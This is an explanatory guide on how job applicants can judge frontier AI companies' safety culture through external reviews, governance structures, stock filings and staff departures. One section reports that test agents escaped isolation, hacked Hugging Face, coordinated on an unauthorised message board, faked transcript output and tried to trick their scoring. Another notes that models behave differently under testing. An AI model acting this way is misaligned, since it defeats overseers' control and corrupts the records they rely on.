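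Both explanations depend on a definition that the company controls. Members of the public could use Gemini 2.5 Pro during those three weeks, whatever Google called the launch. OpenAI's reason is better, because a model weaker than its predecessors adds less risk, but outsiders had to take OpenAI's word for that. One late card is weak evidence of carelessness, so an applicant should count how often cards are late and check whether the company's framework lets it avoid a report by calling a release a "preview".

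### What an outside inspector adds

An inspector with internal access can compare a company's public statements with its private documents and data. The company may limit what the inspector sees, but it does not write the conclusions. A thorough inspection is riskier for a careless company than for a careful one, so agreeing to one is evidence that a company is careful.

How much an outside review exposes a company to criticism depends on its terms, which METR usually sets out at the top of its reports. METR (2025) reviewed safety tests that OpenAI had run on gpt-oss-120b, a model that anyone can download. METR made 17 recommendations, but OpenAI had set guidelines on which recommendations were in scope, and METR needed the company's approval to publish.

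Anthropic had similar power over a review of one part of its August 2026 risk report. According to *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), the company could have vetoed publication or redacted any passage. It did neither, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions. Still, reviewers who know about a veto may soften a draft before the company sees it. These reviewers also worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, so they had little chance of catching anything that version left out. They expected future reviews to have different terms.

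METR had wider access for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, a pilot study of the risk from AI agents working inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. The companies shared internal models and non-public information with METR. Except where the report notes otherwise, they removed nothing important to METR's conclusions.

Payment is less of a problem than access, at least for METR. It took no money from OpenAI or Anthropic for its two big investigations of 2026, though both companies gave it free use of their models, worth about $400,000 at list prices in OpenAI's case. METR could have paid for that use, since it announced in August 2026 that it had raised commitments of around $71 million in six months. But it can't investigate from inside a company without that company's permission.

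The company's power to end the arrangement is therefore the bigger worry. An inspector that embarrasses a company may not be invited back, and there are few other companies to inspect. So far METR's criticism has not had that effect. In a review published in May, METR (2026) accepted Anthropic's view that the risk from automated research was very low but found the company's evidence for it inadequate. Three months later, Anthropic gave METR its longest and deepest access yet. Inspectors also need staff to feel free to talk to them, and OpenAI's staff may feel less free since the company dismissed three safety researchers in October in a dispute that involved METR.

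Applicants can also count a company's outside inspections. Between October 2025 and early November 2026, METR listed seven reviews or tests devoted to Anthropic, three devoted to OpenAI, and none devoted to Google or Meta alone. It also published one large investigation each of Anthropic and OpenAI. These counts can't be used to rank the companies, because other organisations inspect them too and METR has limited staff. An inspection doesn't guarantee that a company was honest. After reviewing an Anthropic pilot report in 2025, METR's reviewers acknowledged that their methods would not be reliable if a developer tried to game them.

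### How Anthropic described its own acceleration

Anthropic's August 2026 risk report included an estimate of how much AI was speeding up the company's research. Faster research leaves less time to find out whether a new model is safe, so Anthropic's policy includes an early-warning threshold for this speedup.

In *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, Brinsa (2026) compares the public version with the private one that METR read. Publicly, Anthropic said that AI had sped up its research a good deal, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Privately, it gave a central estimate just below 2, which it said was more likely to be too high than too low, though the true figure could plausibly exceed 2. METR calculated 1.97 from one of Anthropic's leading indicators.

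The public statement was defensible, but it gave the wrong impression. If the best estimate is 1.97 and the uncertainty is wide, the true figure could easily be above 2. Someone who read only "not yet" would have thought the company was further from 2 than its own staff believed. METR suggested "roughly two" would have been more informative.

METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on 15 July was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the early-warning threshold. METR and Anthropic disagreed about whether Anthropic should have issued a warning, but METR did not accuse it of hiding an immediate danger.

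METR also made its own estimate, described in Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). The equivalent of two and a half full-time staff worked at Anthropic for over eleven weeks, studied internal data and held about fifteen interviews. METR concluded that the company was probably improving its models about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, but would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. An index of benchmark scores gave an estimate of 1.9, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other ways of analysing the scores gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9.

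Those ranges include values below 2, so METR did not prove that Anthropic's estimate was wrong. METR's stronger complaint was that the public wording did not convey what Anthropic's own evidence showed.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative, so readers cannot check most of METR's reasoning. Anthropic said it had cut confidential details that might help its competitors speed up. METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk, and it included a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

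Anthropic's reason is plausible, because even a company that cared only about safety would not want to help competitors move faster. But the same redactions protect its commercial secrets, and an outsider cannot tell which motive was behind a given redaction. Withholding the evidence is a serious problem here because METR thought much of it was open to more than one interpretation, and other experts cannot examine it and offer their own. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) would have liked fewer redactions but accepted them in exchange for getting the report.

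On balance, the episode reflects moderately well on Anthropic. The company presented a sensitive number in a flattering way, but it also gave an outsider the private version and let them publish the discrepancy. A candidate should be most sceptical of the company's own figures when they fall just short of one of its thresholds.

### Two accounts of the Hugging Face break-in

In July 2026, AI agents taking a test of their hacking ability broke into Hugging Face, although the test was supposed to keep them isolated. They also broke into parts of OpenAI's own research systems. On 26 August, OpenAI published its account, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), with a longer technical report. The same day, METR published an investigation by two of its staff and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior,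 reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) summarises their findings.

| Question | OpenAI's summary | Greenblatt's summary |
|---|---|---|
| What period does it cover? | May to July | Almost entirely 7–13 July |
| How many agents took part? | No total | About 1,200 used an unauthorised message board and 700 joined the attack |
| Why did they do it? | Mainly to cheat on their tasks by looking up solutions | Most often to learn how the scoring worked, so that they could trick it |
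| Did they tamper with records? | Not mentioned | More than 7% of the transcripts contained faked output, though the fakes found were easy to spot |
| What did staff know beforehand? | One team saw message-board activity and forbidden internet access in late May | Outside the agreed scope |
| Were the safeguards adequate? | OpenAI was not running its reasoning monitors on these tests | Outside the agreed scope |

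The Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026) reports that, before the outside investigation, people believed only one or two agents were responsible. The attempts to fake records also matter, because staff rely on those records to find out what an agent did. The investigators added that the agents only rarely seemed to want to deceive people.

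But the facts most relevant to safety culture came from OpenAI. In early July the agents' activity crashed an internal system. The security team repaired it, unintentionally wiping the message board, and the tests resumed. The leaders handling the problem did not know about the message board, which another team had noticed in late May. Within days the agents had built a new one, and the attack on Hugging Face followed. As at Ignalina, some people had seen the fault and the organisation did not act on it. OpenAI admitted that it should have responded faster to some early signals, and has since written clearer rules on who must respond and who can stop a run.

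OpenAI was less convincing about its monitoring. It claimed that its current system for monitoring models' reasoning would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. But OpenAI had improved that system after the incident, using what it learned about how these agents behaved, so the claim does not show that the monitoring available in July would have worked as well. The outside investigators did not check the claim because their agreement did not include verifying OpenAI's claims.

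In *METR and Redwood Offer Holy #%^@ Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack*, Mowshowitz (2026) was disappointed by how little OpenAI reflected on its decisions and safety culture. Fortune (2026) listed unanswered questions, including why OpenAI did not stop the tests and pause training after discovering the message board. It also asked why OpenAI gave the investigators only six days on site, limited them to the Hugging Face attack and kept them from using the main model involved.

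On the last point, OpenAI answered that it had shut the model down and that its own researchers could not use it either. It had planned for two days on site, and invited the team back twice when the first data proved insufficient. It also shared about 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' raw reasoning, and Greenblatt called sharing them an excellent precedent. Because the investigators had so little time, they relied heavily on AI to read the transcripts. They mostly used GPT-5.6 Sol, which had carried out roughly 5% of the activity.

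OpenAI deserves some credit for disclosing the late-May warning, which the investigators had no mandate to look for. But applicants don't know whether the team that saw it reported it and got no response, or had no clear way to report it. OpenAI said in August that it was still reviewing how it had handled the early signs.

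## Finding out who can stop a release

Since the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI has written clearer rules on who can stop a test run. Stopping the release of a finished model is harder, because customers and investors are waiting for it and the chief executive may want to go ahead. In the one big public test so far, at OpenAI in 2023, the people with the legal power to refuse lost. An applicant can usually learn from public documents who has that power, but not whether it would hold up in a serious dispute.

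### Five questions about control

1. Who decides whether to release a model? The answer should be a job title or a named committee.
2. Who can veto the decision? A group that only makes recommendations has no veto.
3. Who can overrule or remove the person with the veto? If the chief executive can dismiss a safety officer, the officer's veto lasts only as long as the chief executive tolerates it, so it is not a costly signal.
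4. Who pays that person? Someone whose wealth is mostly company shares may lose money when a launch slips.
5. Has anyone used the power against management's wishes? Until someone does, outsiders are guessing about whether it works.

Sharma (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing raises a costly question*, suggests that investors also ask whether the company could afford a 90-day delay and what happens to managers who bypass a safeguard. Both questions are useful to applicants too, since nobody will want to use a veto that would cause a financial crisis.

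### The OpenAI board crisis of November 2023

In 2023, OpenAI had unusually strong controls on paper. A nonprofit's board controlled the business that sold ChatGPT and could dismiss the chief executive without asking investors. Microsoft had committed about $13 billion to OpenAI but had no board seat.

On Friday 17 November, four of the six directors dismissed Sam Altman, announcing that he had not been "consistently candid" with them. They also removed Greg Brockman, the company's president, as chair of the board, and he left the company the same day. Investors pressed for Altman's return. By Monday, Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, had announced that Altman and Brockman would lead a new research team at Microsoft. More than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees signed a letter threatening to follow them unless the board resigned, and wrote that Microsoft had assured them of jobs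 for everyone. Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist, also signed, though he had voted for the dismissal as a director.

*As Anthropic Goes Public* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) recounts that Altman returned after four days and most of the directors who had removed him left the board. No court or shareholder vote had overruled the directors, so they still had the legal power to keep Altman out, but they would probably have been left running a company with hardly any staff. Employees' threat to leave was credible because Microsoft could employ nearly all of them at once and already had rights to use much of OpenAI's technology. Employees also had money at stake, since they were about to sell some of their shares in a deal that valued OpenAI at around $86 billion.

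The directors also weakened their own position by explaining so little. Employees had to choose between a chief executive they knew and an accusation without details. If the directors had published evidence of a specific danger, more of the staff might have sided with them.

The crisis was an imperfect test of whether a board can stop the release of a dangerous model, because the directors were not trying to block a release. An independent review found that a breakdown in trust, rather than concern about AI safety, had led to the dismissal. Helen Toner, one of the departed directors, later said that Altman had given the board inaccurate information about the company's safety processes, so trust and safety were not entirely separate. Staff might also have accepted a delay to one product more readily than the loss of their chief executive.

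An applicant in October 2023 could reasonably have taken OpenAI's nonprofit board as strong evidence of control, but would have overestimated its power. Although this is only one case, it suggests an addition to the third question. Applicants should ask not only who can legally remove the person with the veto, but also whose cooperation that person would need. At OpenAI, that person needed the cooperation of the employees, the group an applicant would be joining.

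### What OpenAI changed afterwards

In October 2025, OpenAI's business became a public benefit corporation, a company whose directors must balance shareholders' profits against a stated public purpose and the interests of people the company affects. OpenAI's nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, owns 26% of the business and can appoint and remove all of its directors.

OpenAI's releases now go through several levels of review. The internal Safety Advisory Group assesses a model's risks and recommends safeguards, but it has no veto. Altman, or someone designated in his place, decides whether the model is safe enough to release. The foundation's Safety and Security Committee can then require changes or halt the release, even if the model meets the company's own safety thresholds. The committee's authority is set out in a memorandum OpenAI signed with California's attorney general, so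 it would be harder to drop than a promise in the company's safety framework.

The committee's independence is less certain. It is part of the foundation, and many of the foundation's directors are also on the board of the business. Ellen Aprill, a specialist in nonprofit law, told Stokel-Walker that with such an overlap "it's hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits". The foundation's 26% stake in OpenAI adds to the problem, because the foundation has more to give away when the company's value rises.

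OpenAI has taken some steps to separate the two boards. Zico Kolter, the computer scientist who chairs the committee, serves only on the foundation's board. Paul Christiano, a researcher on controlling AI, joined in September 2026 and also serves only on that board, though he attends the business's board meetings as a nonvoting observer. Two such directors can warn of a problem, but the others may outvote them.

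No public record shows the committee halting a release over Altman's objection. Kolter declined to tell the Associated Press in November 2025 whether it had ever done so, because its proceedings are confidential. OpenAI's cancellation of GPT-6.1 Astra does not settle the question, because the company presented it as its own decision rather than the committee's.

The restructuring made the power to stop a release more explicit than it was in 2023. But employees and investors can still refuse to go along with the board's decision, which was the main reason the old board lost.

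### Whether Anthropic's Trust has real power

Anthropic is a public benefit corporation. It added a second safeguard, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees, up to five, elect a majority of the company's directors through a special share. Anthropic (2026) describes the trustees as independent of its management and investors, and they hold no equity in the company. They serve one-year terms and choose their own successors, although Anthropic's founders helped select the first trustees.

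The trustees have little part in everyday release decisions. Under Anthropic's safety framework, the chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the Responsible Scaling Officer have the final say on whether a risk assessment and the resulting release plans are adequate. Anthropic appointed its co-founder Jared Kaplan as the officer in 2024. Each co-founder owns about 240 million shares, worth roughly $20 billion at the company's $1.5 trillion valuation. Even after giving away 80%, as they have all pledged to do, each would have about $4 billion tied to Anthropic's success.

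Sharma points out one exception, which applies when Anthropic wants to go ahead mainly because other companies' systems already pose the risk. In that case, both the board and the Trust must explicitly approve the risk report. This gives each of them a veto over a decision likely to matter in a close race, but the veto comes from a framework that Anthropic calls voluntary and has already rewritten to remove a pause pledge.

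The trustees influence company decisions mostly by choosing directors, who would then have to act. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (2026), from the newsletter Popular AI, reports that Anthropic's stock market filing denies the trustees authority over day-to-day management and strategy. Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026) describes the Trust as able to stop company decisions, which seems too strong for most decisions.

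#### The case that the Trust is powerless

In 2024 Zach Stein-Perlman, who tracks AI companies' safety commitments, published *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* on the forum LessWrong. He worried mainly about a clause that let a large enough majority of shareholders change the Trust without the trustees' consent. Anthropic had not published the agreement, so outsiders could not tell how large that majority had to be or whether a few big investors could form it. If they could, the trustees might keep their power to elect directors only until those directors did something investors disliked.

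Anthropic had described the clause as a failsafe for an experimental structure and explained that the required majority would rise as the Trust gained power. That is a sensible reason for the clause, since trustees who choose their own successors can make mistakes too, but it did not address the complaint about secrecy.

The Trust has since appointed directors, so it has at least some power. Its appointees include Reed Hastings, co-founder of Netflix, and Vas Narasimhan, chief executive of the drug company Novartis, who joined in April 2026. Narasimhan's appointment gave them four of the seven board seats. They held that majority for about a month, until one of them, Jay Kreps, resigned in May.

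According to *Anthropic's corporate structure*, a LessWrong post by loops (2026), his seat was still empty on 7 October. That left three directors elected by the Trust and three elected by shareholders. The shareholder-elected directors included Dario Amodei, the chief executive, and his sister Daniela, the company's president. If the Trust's three directors had voted that month to delay a model and the other three to release it, Dario Amodei would normally have had the deciding vote, because the chief executive could break ties. The Trust had the power to prevent this by filling the seat but had not used it.

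The current trustees are the head of a global health charity, the head of a national security think tank, a former chair of the US Federal Reserve and a Harvard physicist, with one seat vacant. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thinks the Trust looks good as a governance body but not as an AI safety body. Its original members included Christiano, who is now at the OpenAI Foundation. Distinguished outsiders may be more willing than AI specialists to defy a chief executive, but they will depend more on Anthropic's staff to tell them when a model is dangerous.

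Anthropic also filed the trust agreement publicly in October 2026, and its *Public Benefit Report* (2026), which the company plans to publish every year, ends with commentary from the trustees. The filing revealed that shareholders can enforce the Trust's terms in court only if they have held 10% of the relevant voting shares for at least a year, a stake worth tens of billions of dollars at Anthropic's current value. The trustees, the company and the founders have separate rights to enforce the terms, so in practice the Trust depends on them.

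The shareholder clause is still a concern, in a new form, because Mowshowitz reads the filing as allowing the founders and employees together to overrule the Trust. If that reading is right, the people the Trust is supposed to check can dismantle it if they agree, though outside investors can't easily do so. An applicant should ask what the employees' special voting shares cover, because a new employee may receive some.

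The Trust can choose most of Anthropic's board, and a board can replace a chief executive, so calling the Trust "powerless" now goes too far. But there is no public case of the trustees, or the directors they elected, stopping something management wanted to do.

### Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI

The other three companies have no comparable outside body, so an applicant can answer most of the questions quickly.

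Google DeepMind is a division of Google, whose parent, Alphabet, is an ordinary corporation. Gadinis (2026), in *Berkeley Law professor*, reports that in July 2026 a Delaware court described the duty of an ordinary corporation's directors as focusing solely on shareholders' wealth. Directors can still delay a dangerous product, since a disaster would also hurt shareholders, but they have less legal protection for a sacrifice that never benefits them. Under Google's February 2025 safety framework, plans for dealing with dangerous capabilities went to internal councils of company employees. Google's founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, held just over half of Alphabet's votes in 2025.

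The Wall Street Journal reported in 2021 that Google had turned down a request from DeepMind's leaders for a separate legal structure that would give the lab more independence. They had spent years negotiating for it, partly because they didn't think a single company should control powerful AI. Anyone who joined expecting the talks to succeed would have ended up at a lab without that independence.

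At Meta, Mark Zuckerberg is chief executive, chairs the board and holds about 61% of shareholder votes. Other executives may advise against a release, but nobody inside the company can overrule him. Meta's Oversight Board reviews decisions about social media posts and has no power over model releases.

xAI now belongs to Elon Musk's rocket company, SpaceX, which Musk runs and controls. xAI began as a public benefit corporation but gave up that status in 2024, and few people noticed until CNBC reported it more than a year later. Applicants should therefore look up a company's current legal form in official records instead of relying on its founding announcement.

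A controlling founder who cares about safety can accept a loss that other shareholders would resist, so concentrated control does not prove that a company is careless. But an applicant to Meta or xAI is relying almost entirely on one person's judgement, so that person's past decisions deserve more attention than the company's committees.

### What a stock market filing adds

Before a company sells shares to the US public, it must file a registration statement, usually on Form S-1, which applicants can read for free. Unlike a careers page, the statement exposes the company, its directors and the officers who signed it to investor lawsuits under the Securities Act of 1933 if it is false or misleading about something important.

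Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on 26 October, summarizes the company's governance on the cover. The Trust's share elects most of the directors and does nothing else. Another special share gives the seven co-founders, acting together, 50.1% of the votes on most other matters, including the choice of the remaining directors. Neither share pays its holder anything.

Anthropic's leaders had never had extra votes before the founders' share was created, according to The Information's *Anthropic Prepares Supervoting Power for Founders as it Readies for Mega-IPO*. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, quotes a warning that ordinary shareholders "generally will not be able to affect the outcome" of votes. If most of the founders cannot agree, their share follows the public vote. The share disappears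 once the group has had fewer than three founders for 90 days.

Under this arrangement, outside shareholders can't vote out directors for delaying a launch, but they also can't vote them out if they think Anthropic is being reckless. Anthropic also qualifies for an exemption from Nasdaq's usual requirement that an independent committee nominate directors. KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* reports that Anthropic has used the exemption to put Daniela Amodei on its nominating committee. The board's safety and risk committee, by contrast, consists of two directors elected by the Trust.

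A company uses the section on risk factors to warn investors about what could go wrong. Gadinis picks out three of Anthropic's warnings that a candidate for a safety job would want to know about.

- Its models have behaved differently when they detected that someone was testing them.
- Its monitoring does not cover every place where its models run.
- Because Claude writes most of its code, the company may lose sight of how its own processes work.

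Lawyers write risk factors broadly, partly to protect the company from lawsuits, so a warning that something "may" happen reveals little. A statement about something that has already happened is better evidence. A company can also play down a danger in a filing without saying anything false. Mowshowitz found that Anthropic mentioned the risk to human survival only briefly and sounded more like a normal company than it does elsewhere.

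The filing and its attachments also show how much financial pressure a delay would create. *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Google can tie $30 billion of funding to revenue targets. By Mowshowitz's count, Anthropic has committed to spending roughly $800 billion on computing power, though it also had $131 billion on hand. On those figures, it could probably afford to delay one model by 90 days. A pause long enough to cut its growth would be much harder to afford, and that is when an applicant most needs to know who would win a dispute over delaying a release.

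By contrast, SpaceX's June filing described a "Spicy" image mode and an "Unhinged" voice mode in xAI's chatbot, Grok, as giving users more flexibility and control. Gadinis connects this to xAI's reliance on advertising, which rewards a more engaging chatbot, whereas Anthropic sells mainly to businesses that want predictable behaviour. An applicant can use such passages to work out which safety measures help a company's sales and which conflict with them.

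Anthropic's shares began trading on Nasdaq on 19 November 2026 (Scripps News, *Anthropic begins trading as a $1.5 trillion company*, 2026). The company must now file regular reports, so a candidate can compare new risk factors with the October ones, just as they can compare versions of a safety framework. The annual proxy statement, which companies send to shareholders before they vote, will also help with the fourth question because it shows what directors and top executives earn.

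### Which powers have made a difference

| Power | Has anyone used it? | Result |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's board dismissing the chief executive | Yes, in 2023 | He returned after four days |
| State attorneys general setting terms for OpenAI's restructuring | Yes, in 2025 | The nonprofit kept control of the business |
| OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee halting a release | No public case | Unknown |
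| Anthropic's Trust electing directors | Yes | A majority for about a month, then a vacant seat |
| Anthropic's Trust refusing to approve a risk report | No public case | Unknown |

The attorneys general of California and Delaware have the best record. In May 2025, after talks with them, OpenAI dropped a plan under which its nonprofit would mostly have given out grants, with little say over the business. They could have challenged the plan in court, and OpenAI couldn't remove that power. They also didn't need its employees to agree. But they were protecting a charity's assets and purpose, and they don't review individual models.

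Employees have also had power, but at OpenAI in 2023 they used it to restore a chief executive. Forcing a company to stop a release would take a similar number of employees, and many would have to risk the value of their own shares.

In every known case where a frontier company held back a model, including GPT-6.1 Astra and Claude Mythos Preview, management appears to have made the decision. An applicant should therefore treat an independent veto as modest evidence in a company's favour and put more weight on how its current leaders have behaved. The veto matters more to someone who plans to stay for years, because those leaders may leave or change their minds.

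## Reading departures, dismissals and the treatment of objectors

Employees can see how a company's leaders behave when safety costs money. Some employees resign over what they see, while others object and stay, and managers must decide how to treat them. Applicants can learn about both groups, mostly through press reports, but journalists cover dramatic exits and rarely report that a safety team had an ordinary year.

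### Comparing a safety team's losses with the company's

People leave every team, so ten resignations from a safety team mean little until an applicant knows how many people usually leave. Suppose a company loses 15% of its staff in a year, and 10 of the 40 people on its safety team leave. About 6 would have left if the team were like the rest of the company.

The simplest calculation gives each member a separate 15% chance of leaving. The probability that exactly k of the 40 leave is then

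P(k) = C(40, k) × 0.15^k × 0.85^(40 − k)

where C(40, k) is the number of ways of choosing k people from 40. Adding the results for every k from 10 to 40 gives about 0.07. A team with no special problem would therefore lose 10 or more people in about 7% of years.

That is suggestive but weak evidence. An applicant who checks five such companies has almost a 30% chance of finding at least one loss that large by luck. Big losses also happen more often than the formula implies, because colleagues influence one another. If a respected manager moves to a rival, several of the team may follow. A larger team would give clearer evidence. If 25 of 100 safety staff left, the same proportion, the chance of a loss that large by luck would be only about 0.6%.

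The calculation accounts only for luck, so 7% is not the probability that the company is careful. A safety team can also shrink because a rival pays better or because managers reorganised it. An applicant needs to know how often careful companies lose a quarter of their safety staff in a year for any reason, and how often careless ones do. If the figures were 20% and 40%, the likelihood ratio would be 0.5, and an applicant who began 50% confident that the company is careful would drop to about 33%. Both figures are guesses, as any estimates would be at present.

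Companies seldom publish turnover by team, but an applicant can estimate it roughly by looking up where the people named on a safety paper or system card from a year or two ago work now. Doing the same for one of the company's papers on making models more capable gives a comparison. The applicant should choose both papers before looking anyone up. The count will miss people who never appear on papers, and some profiles will be out of date, so it can reveal a difference between departure rates of 10% and 40% but not between 15% and 25%.

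### Who left, when they left and where they went

A senior person's departure usually deserves more attention than a new recruit's, because senior staff see how leaders make decisions. Moves inside a company matter too, and a count of departures would miss them. In July 2024 OpenAI removed Aleksander Mądry from one of its most important safety jobs, head of the Preparedness team for catastrophic risks, and reassigned him to work on AI reasoning. His successor, Joaquin Quiñonero Candela, later left the team. Obsolete's *Top OpenAI Catastrophic Risk Official Steps Down Abruptly* describes this as the second major shake-up in the team's short history and notes that OpenAI had not publicly announced Mądry's removal.

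The date of a departure can suggest the reason for it. AI companies pay staff partly in shares that vest, which means employees own them only after working for a set period. If several people leave just after a vesting date, they may simply have waited for their shares. Someone who leaves just before one gives up money, which makes their stated reason more believable.

Candidates can also look at where departing researchers went. Brandom (2026), in *The AI lab revolving door spins ever faster*, reports that Anthropic was drawing alignment researchers, who work on making AI do what people intend, away from OpenAI. Andrea Vallone, one of OpenAI's senior safety research leads, had just left. Repeated moves from one company to another suggest that safety researchers prefer the second, though they may be following friends or higher pay. Those motives are less likely to explain a move to a lower-paid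 job at a charity.

Applicants should record a departing employee's own reasons separately from other people's guesses. Fortune (August 2024) interviewed Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, about the many colleagues who had left after working on the safety of artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that could match people at most intellectual work. Kokotajlo thought OpenAI was fairly close to building AGI and not ready for the consequences. He suspected that the others agreed but could not speak for all of them. Reporting from this interview that a whole team "quit over safety" would attribute his reasons to colleagues who may not have shared them.

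### What four waves of departures foretold

#### Anthropic's founders, 2021

Anthropic's founders left OpenAI to start their own company in 2021, and they have long presented Anthropic as the more safety-minded of the two. An applicant to OpenAI that year could have taken their exit as a warning, but couldn't have worked out from it what to expect or when. OpenAI did fail to keep its 2023 promise of computing power for safety research, but that was more than two years later.

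Anthropic's founders stood to gain from the comparison with the company they had left, since a new company needs to give people a reason to join. Their departure was also a poor predictor of what they would do themselves. Anthropic dropped its pause pledge in 2026, citing the same competitive pressure that other companies face.

#### OpenAI's superalignment team, 2024

Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike led OpenAI's superalignment team and saw the company from nearly the same position, but they left applicants with opposite messages when they resigned in May 2024. Sutskever wrote that he was confident OpenAI would build AGI safely, while Leike wrote that its "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products" (quoted in IT Brew's *OpenAI’s new safety board is mostly OpenAI executives*, 2024).

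When he resigned, Leike mainly described a promise that OpenAI had already broken, since his team had been short of computing power. This was still valuable to anyone with an offer in June 2024, because they could not have learned it from anything the company had published.

The warnings of 2024 have a mixed record as predictions. Kokotajlo told Fortune that staff who tried to publish research on the risks of AGI felt a "chilling effect" and that OpenAI's communications and lobbying staff had a growing say in what was fit to publish. Tom Cunningham, an economist who left OpenAI in September 2025 over limits on publishing, made a similar complaint. In his farewell message, reported in eWeek's *OpenAI Researcher Leaves, Accusing Company of Silencing Research*, he described his team's work as pulled between serious research and acting as the company's "de facto advocacy arm". But Cunningham's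 research was on the economy, and OpenAI's safety researchers did publish their unflattering paper on a cheating model in March 2025.

The poor monitoring before the Hugging Face break-in fits Leike's complaint well, but OpenAI's decisions in 2026 to pause training and cancel GPT-6.1 Astra do not. An applicant who relied on Leike would have rightly expected neglect, but would have been wrong to conclude that OpenAI would never give up a launch for safety.

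#### xAI, OpenAI and Anthropic, February 2026

At least four senior people left the three companies within about a week in February 2026, several of them with public statements. Tech Brew's *One exit after another* (2026) presents ethical concern as what the departures had in common but acknowledges that the exact reasons varied. That variation matters most for xAI, where an applicant needed to know whether each person who left had mentioned safety.

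xAI's later record was poor. In July the Future of Life Institute dropped the company from fourth place to seventh in its index, and its reviewers found no evidence of a meaningful safety team. But applicants already had better warnings than the resignations. xAI had released Grok 4 without a model card in 2025 and had given up its status as a public benefit corporation in 2024.

Mrinank Sharma, a senior safety researcher at Anthropic, resigned on 9 February with a two-page letter warning that "the world is in peril". Fifteen days later Anthropic removed its commitment to pause. Sharma's letter dealt with broad, interconnected crises, so an applicant who read it that week could hardly have predicted that the pledge would go, though the two events are easy to connect in hindsight.

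#### Jacob Coxon, September 2026

Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic on 8 September reached far more people. He had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic, and he wrote on X that the two companies were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". Huamani (2026) reports in *‘Gambling with our lives’* that two current Anthropic employees replied in agreement.

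Coxon told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that he left two months before any of his shares would have vested. Someone who merely wanted a change could have waited and collected the money, so his timing is evidence that he was sincere, though it cannot show that he was right. He worked on pretraining, the first large stage of building a model, where he would have seen the race for more capable models firsthand. He may have known less about how Anthropic decides whether a model is safe to release.

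The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* points out that Coxon thought both companies' safety work was inadequate given the pressure around it, but did not call it fake. He criticised both companies equally and said he was leaving the industry, so his resignation is relevant to whether to join any frontier company but is little help in choosing between these two.

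It is too early to compare Coxon's warning with Anthropic's later conduct. METR's November estimate that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before fits what he wrote about speed, but a company can speed up without breaking a promise. If the two employees who publicly agreed with him are both still at Anthropic and doing similar work a year later, applicants will have more specific, though modest, evidence that staff can criticise the company openly.

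### Noisy exits and quiet failures

Some dramatic departures probably have little to do with safety. In January 2026 three top executives abruptly left Thinking Machines, the AI company run by Mira Murati, apparently on bad terms. OpenAI quickly hired all three, and Brandom mentions reports that two more employees would follow. He treats the episode as part of a job market in which AI companies struggle to keep employees. An applicant who knew only how many people left and how suddenly might have taken the exits for a protest.

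Careless conduct can also go on for months without a resignation to reveal it. Anthropic ran contractors' conversations without its bioweapon filters for 11 months, and no known departure alerted outsiders to this.

*OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’* (Constantin, 2026) describes a letter that 20 Democrats in the US House of Representatives sent to Sam Altman on 29 October. Citing The New York Times, they wrote that two OpenAI employees had warned executives months before the Hugging Face break-in that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models in testing. The executives replied that the tests had to move fast so that the models could ship on time. If that account is accurate, it is more direct evidence about safety culture than any resignation in this section, because it describes how managers responded to a warning while they could still act on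 it.

Outsiders could not have learned of that exchange by following departures. The OpenAI exits that made news in February concerned advertising and erotica in ChatGPT. The lawmakers are critics of OpenAI and were relying on a newspaper, but they also said the company had left the warnings out of its reply to an earlier letter about the incidents. Casar (2026), the Texas congressman who wrote that letter, had found the reply insufficient even before he knew of the warnings. He thought it revealed significant security errors, including a failure to isolate the test environment properly.

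Silence from former employees can mislead even more, because the company may have used financial pressure to secure it. Until May 2024, OpenAI asked departing staff to sign a non-disparagement agreement, which barred them from criticising the company. Those who refused risked losing vested shares, worth millions of dollars in some cases, and those who signed could not reveal that the agreement existed. Unhappy former staff therefore had a strong reason to keep quiet, so an applicant in 2023 who found few complaints had almost no evidence of whether people left happy. After journalists exposed the practice, OpenAI ended it and said it would not take anyone's vested shares. Praise from people who left before then, including Sutskever's, deserves some suspicion for the same reason.

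### What a whistleblowing policy should contain

A whistleblowing policy sets out how staff may report wrongdoing and how the company will protect them when they do. In June 2024, current and former employees of frontier AI companies published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, which VentureBeat reprinted. They argued that ordinary whistleblower laws were not enough, because those laws mostly protect people who report illegal acts, and many of the risks they worried about were not yet illegal. A company's own policy can protect staff who report some of those risks.

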